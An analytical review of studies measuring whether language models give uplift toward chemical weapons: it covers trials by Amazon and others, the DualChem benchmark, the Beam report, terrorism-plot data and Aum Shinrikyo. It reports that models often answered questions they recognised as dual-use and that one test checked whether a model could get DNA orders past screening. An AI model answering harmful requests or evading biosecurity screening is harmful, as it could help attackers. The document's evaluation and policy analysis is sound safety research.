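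Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the power, but the researchers don't state how many comparisons they corrected for. If the experts scored five stages of each chemical plan, there were 17 technical measures and 12 operational ones. Correcting for all 29 would raise the smallest difference that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting to about 0.72 standard deviations, or 14 points in the same example. A real gain of 10 points on one measure would then reach significance only about 35% of the time. The revised plans would also have to pass, though a model that improved many measures at once would have more chances to meet the rule.

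Low scores also make the 10-point threshold hard to reach. The technical experts gave new plans made with the model an average delivery chance of 12%, so plans made with a search engine would have had to average 2% or less for the gain to reach 10 points. If the model had doubled the chance from 6% to 12%, that measure could not have met the rule even with thousands of participants. Whether a doubling from such a low starting point matters is a policy judgement, but under the rule it is immaterial.

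This limit applies less to accuracy and completeness, where scores probably had more room to rise, so the lack of a confirmed improvement there is more informative. The trial is good evidence that this model did not give people with a little chemistry training a large technical gain, though a moderate gain remains possible.

### Did the model improve the revised plans?

The operational improvement in revised plans may not have come from the model. The revising group had four more hours and a second look at their own work, which could have improved the plans without a model's help, and no group revised its plans with only a search engine.

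The operational experts' estimates partly support this explanation. They gave revised chemical plans an average delivery chance of 28%, but new plans made with the model only 17%. Participants had used the model for both, so access to it cannot explain the difference. The revised plans had taken ten hours of work and the new ones six. The pattern was similar for biological plans (29% and 21%) and radiological plans (28% and 21%), but nuclear plans averaged 14% in both cases.

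The model may still be better at improving a draft than at helping to write one. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift could differ, and that in at least one subject they moved in opposite directions. A fourth group revising its plans with a search engine would have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time. Without such a group, the operational gain is only weak evidence of uplift, though it is a reason to run another test.

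Extra time did not seem to help with the chemistry itself, since the technical experts rated revised plans and new plans as having almost the same chance of delivery. The participants may have lacked the knowledge to spot technical mistakes in their plans, but the trial did not test this.

### Inconsistent figures and the developer's role

Some of the paper's figures don't agree. The group sizes for the four subjects add up to 531, but the total given elsewhere is 527. The paper also lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but gives their total as 67. This second difference probably arises because the radiological and nuclear parts each had 11 technical experts, who were largely the same people, and counting them once gives 67.

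The 69% for expert-level instruction is described as a share of plans in one place and of conversations in another. Plans seem more likely, because 62 of the 90 assisted chemical plans would be 69%, and the figures for the other subjects also match whole numbers of plans. These inconsistencies would not change the chemical result, but they make the analysis harder to check.

Amazon tested its own model, so it had an interest in finding little uplift. It worked with an outside firm and published an unfavourable result for the radiological part, which makes serious bias less likely. It then trained the model on examples aimed at the problems it found, updated its content filters and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. No independent group has confirmed the first results or the retest. The paper does not name the model or state which safeguards were active during the trial,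 so an outsider cannot tell how much the model's refusals affected the scores.

Finally, the estimates of success are opinions about written plans. Experts can recognise a chemically impossible reaction, but the SynthBench results suggest that it is hard to predict whether a plausible one will work. Gupta and colleagues accept this limit because nobody could ethically carry out the plans.

### DualChem

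*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could come from either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. They cover designing molecules, synthesis, purification, checking the product and managing information. A question about how to remove the last traces of acid from a white powder would be similarly ambiguous. It might come from a student who has made aspirin or from somebody with a dangerous product, and the wording alone would not show which.

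Chemistry experts wrote the questions and reviewers with PhDs checked them. Scale developed the benchmark with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the US standards institute. CAISSI and other government experts advised on the scope and question categories. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, as they have been able to do with WMDP-Chem since 2024.

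Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model reached about 67%. The models often identified a possible harmful use for a question but answered it anyway, and their ratings of risk severity agreed only weakly with those of experts. FedScoop reports that the research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

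The human result is the more direct evidence of uplift. A model's help raised the scores of participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry by half, from about 32% to about 48%, but they still got more than half the questions wrong. Sehwag does not break these errors down by type, so the figures don't show whether the model mainly prevented mistakes about structures, reagents or laboratory technique.

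The announcement also leaves out the number of participants, which strongly affects the precision of the 16-point gain. Suppose the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 15 points. With 10 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 30 points, which is compatible with almost no help. With 100 in each group, it would run from about 12 to 20, which would be strong evidence of a substantial gain.

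An even greater uncertainty is whether participants without a model could search the internet, which the announcement does not state. FedScoop describes uplift as help beyond what a person already knows, which would fit a comparison with people working from memory. That would measure something different from the Amazon trial. If a search engine alone could raise the score from 32% to 45%, for example, the model would add only three points beyond search. If participants already had a search engine when they scored 32%, all 16 points would count as uplift in the sense used in the Amazon trial.

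It would also help to know the format of the questions. A score of 32% would be close to guessing if each question had four options, but would show real knowledge if people had to write their own answers.

People with a model scored slightly below the average for models working alone and far below the best models. The announcement does not identify the model that participants used, so it may not have been one of the best. Alternatively, people may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models alone often did better than novices who used them, even though the novices were about four times as accurate with a model as with the internet alone.

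### Anthropic's trial of 2024

In Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, the only human trial before 2026 that included chemistry was one Anthropic ran with Claude 3 in 2024. It had 30 experts in three groups and combined questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested both the ordinary model and a "helpful-only" version trained to answer requests without the usual refusals. The trial found no significant uplift.

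This result is now mainly of historical interest because Claude 3 is several generations old. It was also weak evidence at the time. A comparison of two groups of 10 people has 80% power only for differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, and the summary does not show how much of the material was chemical. The model could therefore have helped considerably with chemistry without producing a significant result.

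The summary also describes the method of Anthropic's 2024 assessment inconsistently. A table presents it as a controlled trial with three groups, but the main text lists it among assessments that relied on expert judgement and had no control groups. In either case, the finding of "no significant uplift" should carry little weight.

### How both 2026 results can hold

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. The two chemical studies measured quite different things:

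| | Gupta and colleagues | Sehwag |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Some chemistry training but no completed degree | Bachelor's degree in chemistry |
| Task | Write or revise a complete plan | Answer chemistry questions |
| Comparison | Search engine | Not stated in the announcement |
| Measure | Experts' scores and estimates of success | Share of correct answers |
| Result | No technical uplift | Rise from about 32% to about 48% |

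The participants in the two studies did not overlap in chemistry training, because the Amazon trial excluded people who had finished a chemistry degree. A model could be more useful to graduates, who may know which details to ask for and notice when an answer contradicts basic chemistry, while someone who has taken one course might accept the mistakes. It could also be less useful to graduates because they have less to learn. Neither study compared people with different levels of training, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

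The tasks alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose that a plan succeeds only if a person gets four separate chemistry problems right, each as hard as a typical DualChem question. Raising the success rate on each problem from 32% to 48% would raise the chance of getting all four right from 1% to 5%. Success would be about five times as likely, but the gain of four percentage points is less than half of what the Amazon rule requires. The same model could therefore produce a clear improvement on DualChem and no material uplift in complete plans.

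These figures are only an illustration, because real problems are not independent and a person can sometimes notice a failure and try again. They show why a result on separate questions cannot be converted directly into a result on whole plans, and how the choice between percentage points and ratios can determine whether a study reports uplift.

DualChem's questions cover laboratory work, while the plans in the Amazon trial also included practical and organisational stages. A model that improved the chemistry might have little effect on a plan's estimated chance of success if the experts thought the plan would fail for other reasons. This explains the low estimates for whole plans better than it explains the lack of technical uplift, because the separate technical scores should have captured better chemistry at the production stage.

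The models differed too. Amazon tested one unreleased model, and the DualChem participants may have used a stronger one. One of the results may also be misleading. The Amazon trial could have missed a moderate technical gain, and the DualChem gain could shrink or disappear if the comparison group had a search engine.

A single trial could test several of these explanations. It would recruit people with and without chemistry degrees, randomly assign them to use a search engine alone or with a language model, and have everyone answer separate questions and write a complete procedure for a harmless compound. Because the compound would be harmless, participants could then try the procedure in a laboratory, and the researchers could record which errors stopped them and which they corrected.

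## Why biology has had more human trials

Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies from 2023 to 2026, including their own, in which either people used a model to work on weapons-related tasks or experts scored a model's answers. Nine are wholly or mainly about biology. The other two, Anthropic's trial of 2024 and the Amazon trial, cover chemistry along with the other kinds of weapon. DualChem and a biological trial by the AI developer Reflection AI bring the total to thirteen by December 2026, of which ten are on biology and three include chemistry.

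### Counting the trials

The oldest study on the list is a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, in which chatbots gave non-scientists biological information that somebody could misuse. In 2024, RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI each compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet. In 2025, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial and a separate planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Amazon had three experts score answers from its model Nova Premier. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest laboratory trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

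| Year | Study | Subject | Size | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Soice and colleagues | Biology | About 3 groups | No |
| 2024 | RAND | Biology | 15 teams | No |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Biology | 100 people | No |
| 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3) | All four kinds of weapon | 30 experts | No |
| 2025 | Anthropic (laboratory trial) | Biology | 8 people | Yes |
| 2025 | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Biology | 10 people | Yes |
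| 2025 | Anthropic (Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) | Mainly biology | 8 to 10 people per group | No |
| 2025 | Amazon (Nova Premier) | Biology | 3 experts, 120 prompts | No |
| 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Biology | 57 people | No |
| 2026 | Hong and colleagues | Biology | 153 people | Yes |
| 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | All four kinds of weapon | 527 people | No |
| 2026 | Sehwag (DualChem) | Chemistry | Not in the announcement | No |
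| 2026 | Reflection AI | Biology | 20 people | No |

Gupta and colleagues list the study by Zhang and colleagues as "Arora et al.", so anyone who combines their list with another could count the study twice.

The table omits AISI's comparison of novices writing a virology protocol and later Anthropic trials with PhD-level biologists, all of which would make the imbalance larger. It may also omit chemical results that would make it smaller. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes combining automated tests with independent human uplift studies to judge the model against a threshold for all four kinds of weapon.

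Chemistry accounts for a larger share of trial participants than of trials. In the Amazon trial, 137 people worked on chemical plans and 139 on biological ones. But the three laboratory trials, with a total of 171 participants, were all biological. No published wet-lab trial appears to have tested whether a model helps people with chemistry. AISI's internal laboratory studies may be an exception, because AISI does not state which subjects they covered.

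Chemistry lacks a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices could attend up to 39 laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so filtering cannot explain a lack of benefit. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, although people who had them made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. A similar trial in chemistry could show whether people notice a model's mistakes while they work and recover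 from them, which written plans and test questions cannot show.

### The Beam report

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows the same imbalance within one company's assessment. Beam is the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download, run or modify. For biological risk, the company used four sets of knowledge questions, two tasks in which the model designs DNA sequences with software tools, a test of refusals and a human trial. For chemical risk, the only test the report describes is WMDP-Chem, the multiple-choice benchmark from 2024. The report also mentions an outside evaluation, but the chemical section does not describe it.

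The 20 people in the human trial had no scientific or technical background and no education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert graded each plan against 14 criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one plan with 56 points accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

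No group worked without a model, so the trial compares two models and does not measure uplift. The low scores still limit the possible average uplift, because nobody can score below zero and a group with a search engine could therefore have averaged at most 0.4 points less than the Beam group. However, ten people are too few to rule out a model that occasionally helps greatly. If one user in ten could write a good plan with Beam, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that nobody in a group of ten did. Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift is therefore plausible for typical users but poorly supported for exceptional ones.

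Beam answered 62.4% of the WMDP-Chem questions correctly, and the models tested ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. After allowing for guessing, 62.4% corresponds to knowing about half of the answers. Reflection AI acknowledges that a higher score would not by itself show an ability to help make chemical weapons. It concludes that releasing Beam adds little to the risk, largely because people can already download open-weight models that score higher.

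This is a reasonable argument about the knowledge that the questions test. But it does not establish how much Beam or any of the other models would help a person, and Beam could look unremarkable beside the others even if they all provided substantial uplift. Reflection AI also concludes that Beam does not make harmful chemical activity more accessible. To test that, it would need to observe what people can do with the model. In the biological section, the company says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models, but it does not mention a chemical trial.

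### The size of the worst case

Developers' explanations for putting biology first are hard to find. Reflection AI says it chose its virus because the virus could cause a pandemic and the scientific literature already describes its reconstruction, but it does not say why it ran no chemical trial. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an anonymous newsletter article, says OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for its combined biological and chemical category. The article calls the focus on biology defensible because a biological weapon can spread and could cause more casualties.

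That account of OpenAI's practice is second-hand, and the article is careless with at least one source. It presents the OPCW's 2026 report on AI as an official acknowledgement that biological tests leave chemical risks undertested, but the commentary it cites for this criticism is from November 2025, four months before the report came out.

The worst-case explanation also appears in the comments on *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher with a PhD in chemistry who has worked on language models. A reader comments that an engineered pathogen could cause a global pandemic, and that no chemical weapon seems able to do comparable harm. The researcher accepts that a pathogen can multiply after its release, while the harm from a chemical is limited by the amount made and released.

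One reply is that chemical attacks are more frequent, even if they are smaller. The database that Gupta and colleagues use contains more than four times as many chemical plots as biological ones. But if the worst biological attack would kill a million people and the worst chemical attack a thousand, the chemical one would have to be a thousand times as likely to cause the same expected number of deaths, and a ratio of four to one would be far too small. However, few plots of either kind come close to the worst case, and a count of plots of all sizes doesn't show how likely the worst attacks of each kind are.

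The researcher has a different reply, which does not depend on the two worst cases being equal. Chemistry requires its own skills, such as planning a synthesis, working out why a reaction failed and scaling up, and a biology test may not show whether a model helps with them. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that each subject needs its own evaluation, because the model they tested gave the most uplift in the radiological domain and the least in biology. If their finding holds for other models, a developer that tests only biology could be testing the subject in which its model helps least.

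A larger worst case can justify spending more on biology, but it doesn't necessarily justify running every laboratory trial in biology. Doubling a trial's participants reduces the margin of error by only about 29%, while a first chemical trial, even a small one, would provide an estimate where none exists. Someone who considers biology ten times as important could therefore still learn more from a first chemical trial than from another biological one.

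### Thresholds written around mass casualties

Developers' safety thresholds may reinforce the preference for biology, though this is an inference and none of the sources gives it as a reason. Amazon's trial considered only attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. As a developer raises such a minimum, a larger share of the scenarios above it will involve something that spreads. One commenter on the LessWrong post worries mainly about targeted poisonings, which would fall below Amazon's minimum regardless of how much a model helped with them.

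A minimum of 100 casualties does not exclude chemical weapons, however. Amazon wrote a chemical scenario that met it, and some past chemical attacks have caused that many casualties. The scope of a safety framework does not determine which weapons are studied, either. Amazon's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, yet the 2025 study in which experts scored Nova Premier's answers was biological.

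Joint thresholds give developers a more direct reason to neglect chemistry. Suppose a company expects its model to reach a "chemical or biological" threshold through biology first. Once biological tests show that the model may have reached it, the company has to add safeguards whatever a chemical test finds. From the company's point of view, the chemical test would then cost money without changing whether safeguards are needed. But the test could affect which safeguards the company builds, because a filter designed around virology may miss dangerous questions about chemistry.

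### Safe substitutes, the law and danger to participants

Biological trials can use harmless or less dangerous organisms in place of dangerous ones. Many techniques are the same for both, so researchers can watch people carry them out without anyone handling a potential weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues as modelling parts of a procedure for making viruses from genetic material. Biologists' use of such substitutes is documented, but the claim that it helps explain the lack of chemical trials is an inference.

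Chemistry also has harmless substitutes, such as the aspirin that students make in teaching laboratories. A trial could use one that takes several steps to make and is unfamiliar to the participants, so that they could not rely on memory. It would test whether they can follow a route, convert quantities, recognise a failed reaction and use a model's advice to correct it.

A harmless synthesis would not show whether someone could work safely with a very toxic substance, or whether a model's advice is equally good for compounds that the scientific literature covers less fully. Biological substitutes have the same limitation, since a person who can grow a harmless organism may be unable to handle a dangerous one, but researchers still consider those trials worth running.

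Researchers already recruit people to answer questions about ordinary chemistry. For *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, five undergraduates and five participants at PhD level each answered 100 questions on organic synthesis. They received the same text and images as the models and answered from their own knowledge and laboratory experience, without a search engine or a model. The study therefore did not measure uplift.

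A laboratory trial of a harmless synthesis need not be much larger than the biological trial by Hong and colleagues. If 30% of people would succeed with the internet alone and a model would raise this to 50%, a trial would need about 93 people in each group, or 186 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the synthesis took four sessions, they would need 744 sessions in total. The 153 people in the biological trial had up to 39 sessions each, so they could have used nearly 6,000. These figures leave out supervision. A short synthesis might also be so easy that most people would succeed without a model, leaving little room for improvement.

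The law only partly explains why biology has had more human trials. The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out a trial in which participants carry out a plan like those in the Amazon study. But biological weapons are also illegal, and biologists use substitutes instead. Chemists could do the same, since the treaty does not forbid harmless syntheses. The ethical objection that Gupta and colleagues raise to carrying out attack plans applies to all four kinds of weapon, so it cannot explain why biology has laboratory trials and chemistry has none.

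Danger to participants is probably a more serious obstacle, although no source gives it as a reason. Common reagents can burn skin, catch fire or give off harmful fumes, so a novice who follows a wrong instruction may get hurt. If a model leaves out a cooling step, for example, it could cause an accident even when the product is harmless. A supervisor would therefore have to check the instructions or be ready to step in, but if the supervisor corrects a mistake, researchers can no longer see what it would have led to.

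Researchers could partly solve this by recording a separate outcome, neither a success nor an ordinary failure, whenever the supervisor stops a participant before a dangerous step. They could then report how often a model's advice led to such a stop. That number would be useful because an error that injures a novice also limits how much a model can help with harmful work. But the researchers would not know whether the participant would have noticed the problem in time without the supervisor.

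Neither legal limits nor physical danger explains why chemistry has had so few trials based on written work. Writing a plan exposes nobody to chemicals, and the Amazon trial shows that researchers can run this kind of study in chemistry on the same scale as in biology.

### Controls on materials

If the main obstacle to making a chemical weapon is obtaining the ingredients, better instructions will make less difference, and trials of those instructions will seem less urgent. In the opinion article *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that export controls have influenced which poisons lone attackers try to make. This would support the view that access to materials matters more than know-how. Evaluators may run fewer chemical trials for this reason, but that is an inference.

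The explanation is partly plausible because a chemist needs enough ingredients to make the intended amount of product, while an organism can multiply from a small sample. Controls on ingredients could therefore restrict chemical weapons more than similar controls restrict biological ones. But the OPCW's working group considers both tacit knowledge and access to materials to be obstacles.

Biology also has controls on materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and one of Reflection AI's two DNA-design tasks tested whether a model could get sequences past such screening. Since material controls were a reason to run that test, they are a poor reason to skip human trials in chemistry, particularly as obtaining resources was one of the stages in the chemical plans that Amazon's experts graded.

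*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) questions how much of an obstacle tacit knowledge is, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case suggests that a lack of practical training does not always stop a determined person, which makes errors in written instructions more important. But he did this before chatbots like today's existed, which suggests that such a person may succeed without a model and would leave less for the model to add. A single case cannot show which effect is more common, and people who tried and failed are less likely to become known.

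### Unpublished results and the supply of tests

Evaluators may have run more chemical trials than the public knows about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on the risks of open-weight models, notes that misuse assessments often give little detail about how evaluators carried them out. Governments and companies also have good reasons to withhold details of chemical tests.

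Secrecy alone would create an imbalance only if evaluators were more secretive about chemistry than about biology. They may be, but no source gives evidence of this, and they have the same reasons to withhold details in both fields. Developers could settle the question without publishing anything dangerous by stating how many chemical trials they have run, how many people took part and whether anyone worked in a laboratory. According to the same paper, human uplift trials increasingly influence decisions about releasing and governing models, so outsiders have a strong reason to ask for at least this information.

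The LessWrong post offers another explanation, based on who designs the tests. The researcher reports that people in the field tend to assume "chemical safety evaluations" means biological ones. The post argues that Covid-19 and advances in synthetic biology have strongly shaped biosecurity work, and warns that tests may concentrate on pathogens if most of their designers are biologists. These are one person's observations, and the post gives no figures for staff or funding. It is still an inference that biosecurity groups have more money and that this explains the number of trials.

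Reflection AI's choice of tests fits this explanation. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed or helped develop at least four of the seven automated biological tests and supplied the human comparison figures for the other three. A developer can use such tests without recruiting its own specialists. For chemistry, Reflection AI used a public benchmark that was more than two years old. The choice may reflect which tests were available more than how dangerous the company considered each subject.

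However, a shortage of ready-made tests does not fully explain the lack of a human trial in chemistry. Nemesys Insights helped design the grading criteria for Reflection AI's biological trial, and had already worked with Amazon on a trial that included chemical plans. Reflection AI could probably have asked the same firm for a small written trial in chemistry. Cost or lower priority is therefore a more likely reason for not running one than a lack of people who knew how.

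## What past chemical and biological plots show

Trials and benchmarks end well before an attack, so the only evidence about complete attempts comes from past plots. Known chemical plots have been about twice as likely as biological ones to lead to an attack. But many chemical attackers used substances that industry already produces, so this difference is weak evidence that chemical weapons are easier to make. Their success also shows little about how hard it is to follow a synthesis route or how a wrong instruction would affect an attempt.

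### The POICN database

Gupta and colleagues based their reliability thresholds on the *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN)* database, maintained by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers attacks, failed attempts and plots by people with an ideological motive, as well as "protoplots", in which someone took an early step, such as obtaining a manual, but had no definite plan. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) describes 517 events between 1990 and 2017. Ackerman is also an author of the Amazon study.

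Gupta and colleagues left out protoplots and cases in which someone apparently wanted a weapon only to make threats. The remaining plots had these outcomes:

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Plots with an apparent intent to release an agent | 387 | 89 |
| Plots that led to the use of an agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| Plots that caused 100 or more casualties | 11 (3%) | 0 |

Four of the biological plots caused 10 or more casualties. None caused 100 or more, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 23 of the plots got as far as using an agent. Of the 214 chemical plots that used an agent, 11 (about 5%) caused 100 or more casualties. At that rate, there would be a 30% chance (0.949²³) that none of 23 biological attacks would cause that many. The database also can't be used to test the argument that an engineered pathogen could cause a pandemic, because it includes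 no release of such a pathogen.

Most chemical attacks did little harm. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an expert committee's study of US strategy, researchers could confirm deaths in only about 12% of the chemical attacks in the POICN database and injuries in about 40%. Fewer than a dozen perpetrators caused most of the casualties.

### What the attackers used

The National Academies found that at least 90 of roughly 200 chemical attacks involved toxic industrial chemicals or materials, which companies make and transport for ordinary purposes. Nineteen attacks, or about 10%, involved substances listed only as military agents. In others, the attackers used tear gas or pepper spray.

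The committee classified each substance by its main use, not by how the attackers got it, so the figure of 19 doesn't count successful syntheses. Some of the military agents may have come from old stockpiles, and some attackers may have made an industrial chemical themselves. Still, given the breakdown, most of the 214 plots that led to an attack probably involved no difficult synthesis. A mistake in a synthesis route can't stop an attacker who buys or steals a finished chemical.

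In the same breakdown, plots with military agents led to an attack almost as often as plots with industrial chemicals. For the most common substances, the figures were 19 of 49 incidents (39%) and 82 of 193 (42%) respectively. The numbers are small, and one incident may appear under several substances. A likely explanation is that different people were involved. Large organisations with money and staff carried out some of the attacks with military agents, while many plots with easily available chemicals ended before anyone used them. The share of plots that lead to an attack therefore depends on the plotters and the police as well as on the chemistry.

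The biological figures also mix different tasks, because START counts toxins, which are poisons from living things, as biological. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes an updated version of the database in which 51% of the biological events involved a toxin. It records no biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin. Comparing 55% with 26% therefore does not compare synthesising a chemical with growing a pathogen.

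The National Academies consider the technical barriers to making nerve agents "extremely high". Federal agencies told the Academies' committee that terrorists mostly act opportunistically, misusing chemicals that already exist. The difficulty of synthesis may be one reason, but availability alone could explain the choice, since someone who can get a harmful substance ready-made doesn't need to learn how to make one.

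### Missing and repeated cases

START's researchers use only public sources and do not interview investigators. Their database therefore misses plotters who give up without telling anyone, which makes the share of plots that led to an attack look too high. If 200 more people had planned a chemical attack and quietly abandoned it, the true share would be 214 of 587, or 36%, instead of 55%.

Attacks missing from the data have the opposite effect. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological material in 1990 without harming anyone, and the authorities did not notice. If 20 other biological attacks also failed unnoticed, including them would raise the share of biological plots that led to the use of an agent from 26% to 39% (43 of 109). That would close most of the gap between biological and chemical plots if the chemical figure stayed nearer 36% than 55%. Both numbers of missing cases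 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

A plot can also end for reasons unrelated to science. If the police arrest someone before any laboratory work begins, the database records an unsuccessful plot but has no evidence of the person's skill in chemistry. Other plotters change their minds. Binder found that of 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, at least 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. He suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks, and recommends more detailed case studies. Such studies could show how often a technical mistake ended a plot.

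The cases are also not independent. Five organisations carried out 100 of the roughly 200 chemical attacks in the National Academies' figures. In 1998, Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group. In Binder's updated data, at least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. An armed group that controls territory has time, space and people that a lone novice lacks, so 55% is not an estimate of the novice's chance of success.

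POICN also largely excludes crimes without an ideological motive, which START now collects separately. This exclusion matters when assessing how much expertise an attacker needs. Binder describes 12 criminals who each killed at least five people, 203 in all, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. The National Academies, however, report that people with more education were more likely to succeed in using a chemical or biological agent. The data behind both findings are very incomplete because the education of most perpetrators is unknown. The findings may also describe different kinds of crime, since a poisoner with access to a ready-made substance may need little scientific knowledge.

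### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo allows a closer comparison because it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. It began as a yoga school in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, its leader, Shoko Asahara, changed his aim from surviving a predicted apocalypse to causing one.

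| | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| People | Its head had studied virology at doctoral level | Members with considerable skill in synthesis |
| Money | A share of the millions of dollars spent on unconventional weapons | A share of the same money |
| Time | Releases in 1990 and 1993 | Production site under construction in 1990, deadly attacks in 1994 and 1995 |
| Outcome | No known human casualties | 14 to 20 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries |

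The two attacks in the last column used a nerve agent, first in Matsumoto and then on the Tokyo subway. The National Academies give 14 deaths in all, while *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news article on the Center for a New American Security's website, gives 20. Bleek does not break down the spending by programme, so the chemical programme may have succeeded partly because it had more money.

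Even the chemical programme took about four years to go from building a production site to killing anyone. Aum dismantled its facilities in late 1990, after the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase and members feared a raid. The cult was also better at making nerve agent than at spreading it. The National Academies describe the method of release in Tokyo as crude and inefficient, and think a better one could have caused far more casualties.

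### Why the biological programme failed

Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with former senior members. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical programme because it had killed people. The interviews, some of which were held in prison, took place many years after the events, so memory and self-interest may have affected the accounts. The subtitle of *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999), "A case study in the serial propagation of misinformation", indicates that misinformation had also been a problem for some time.

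Danzig's explanation is that the two fields demand different skills. CNAS quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The head of the biological programme knew about viruses but was trying to grow bacteria. The equipment and materials for the chemical work were also easier to buy at the time.

This fits the view that written instructions are more useful in chemistry than in biology, but the condition "appropriately trained" matters. Aum's chemists had relevant skills, while its chief biologist was working outside his speciality, so the difference in outcome could come from their training rather than from the subjects.

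Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks the cult most likely never obtained harmful organisms. But he lists so many other problems, including with production and release, that he doubts having harmful organisms would have been enough. Some blame incompetence for the fact that one of the organisms was a harmless strain, and others have suggested sabotage or a trial run. Danzig and colleagues think the members may have known it was harmless and planned to alter it, though Bleek calls this speculative.

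Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) puts more weight on the organisation, arguing that information and expertise are not enough without good management and a suitable working environment. Aum is one of her examples. The CNAS account supports her argument, since senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara and fear of the police repeatedly interrupted the work. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) instead emphasises how demanding the task is, because Aum failed despite its money, staff and motivation.

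An accurate language model might have helped Aum if the cult failed because it lacked knowledge, but would have helped less if it failed because nobody would tell the leader that the work was going badly. One episode suggests the second explanation. The cult tested its first biological product on mice, which showed no ill effects, and released large amounts of it despite this evidence of an error.

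### The Norwegian case

The RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey is about biological weapons, but one of its main examples is the Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive. Brent and McKelvey argue that his case shows a determined person can complete complex technical work, that the elements that make such work succeed can be put into words, and that language models can supply those words. They tried to show the last point in conversations with three models from 2024 about recreating a virus.

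The June 2025 preprint concludes that existing safety assessments underestimate the risk because they mistakenly assume that a weapons developer needs hands-on skill. The conversations are evidence of how good the models' instructions are, but not of whether a novice could carry them out.

If the man in the Norwegian case did learn mainly from written material, his success is good evidence that some people can do complex chemistry without a teacher. One known success does not show how often people would succeed, because the rate could be one in five or one in five hundred, depending on how many people tried.

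The case is also less relevant to tasks that differ more from making an explosive. Some skills could carry over to making a toxic chemical, since both involve reactions, purification and dangerous substances. But the compounds and reactions differ, and a toxic chemical also has to reach its victims, which Aum found difficult even after a successful synthesis. Growing a pathogen is even less similar, so the case fits a discussion of chemical weapons better than the biological argument for which Brent and McKelvey use it.

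The man is almost certainly Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto recommended biological weapons, but that no evidence has emerged that he obtained a pathogen or the ability to produce one. He may never have tried, so this doesn't show that he would have failed.

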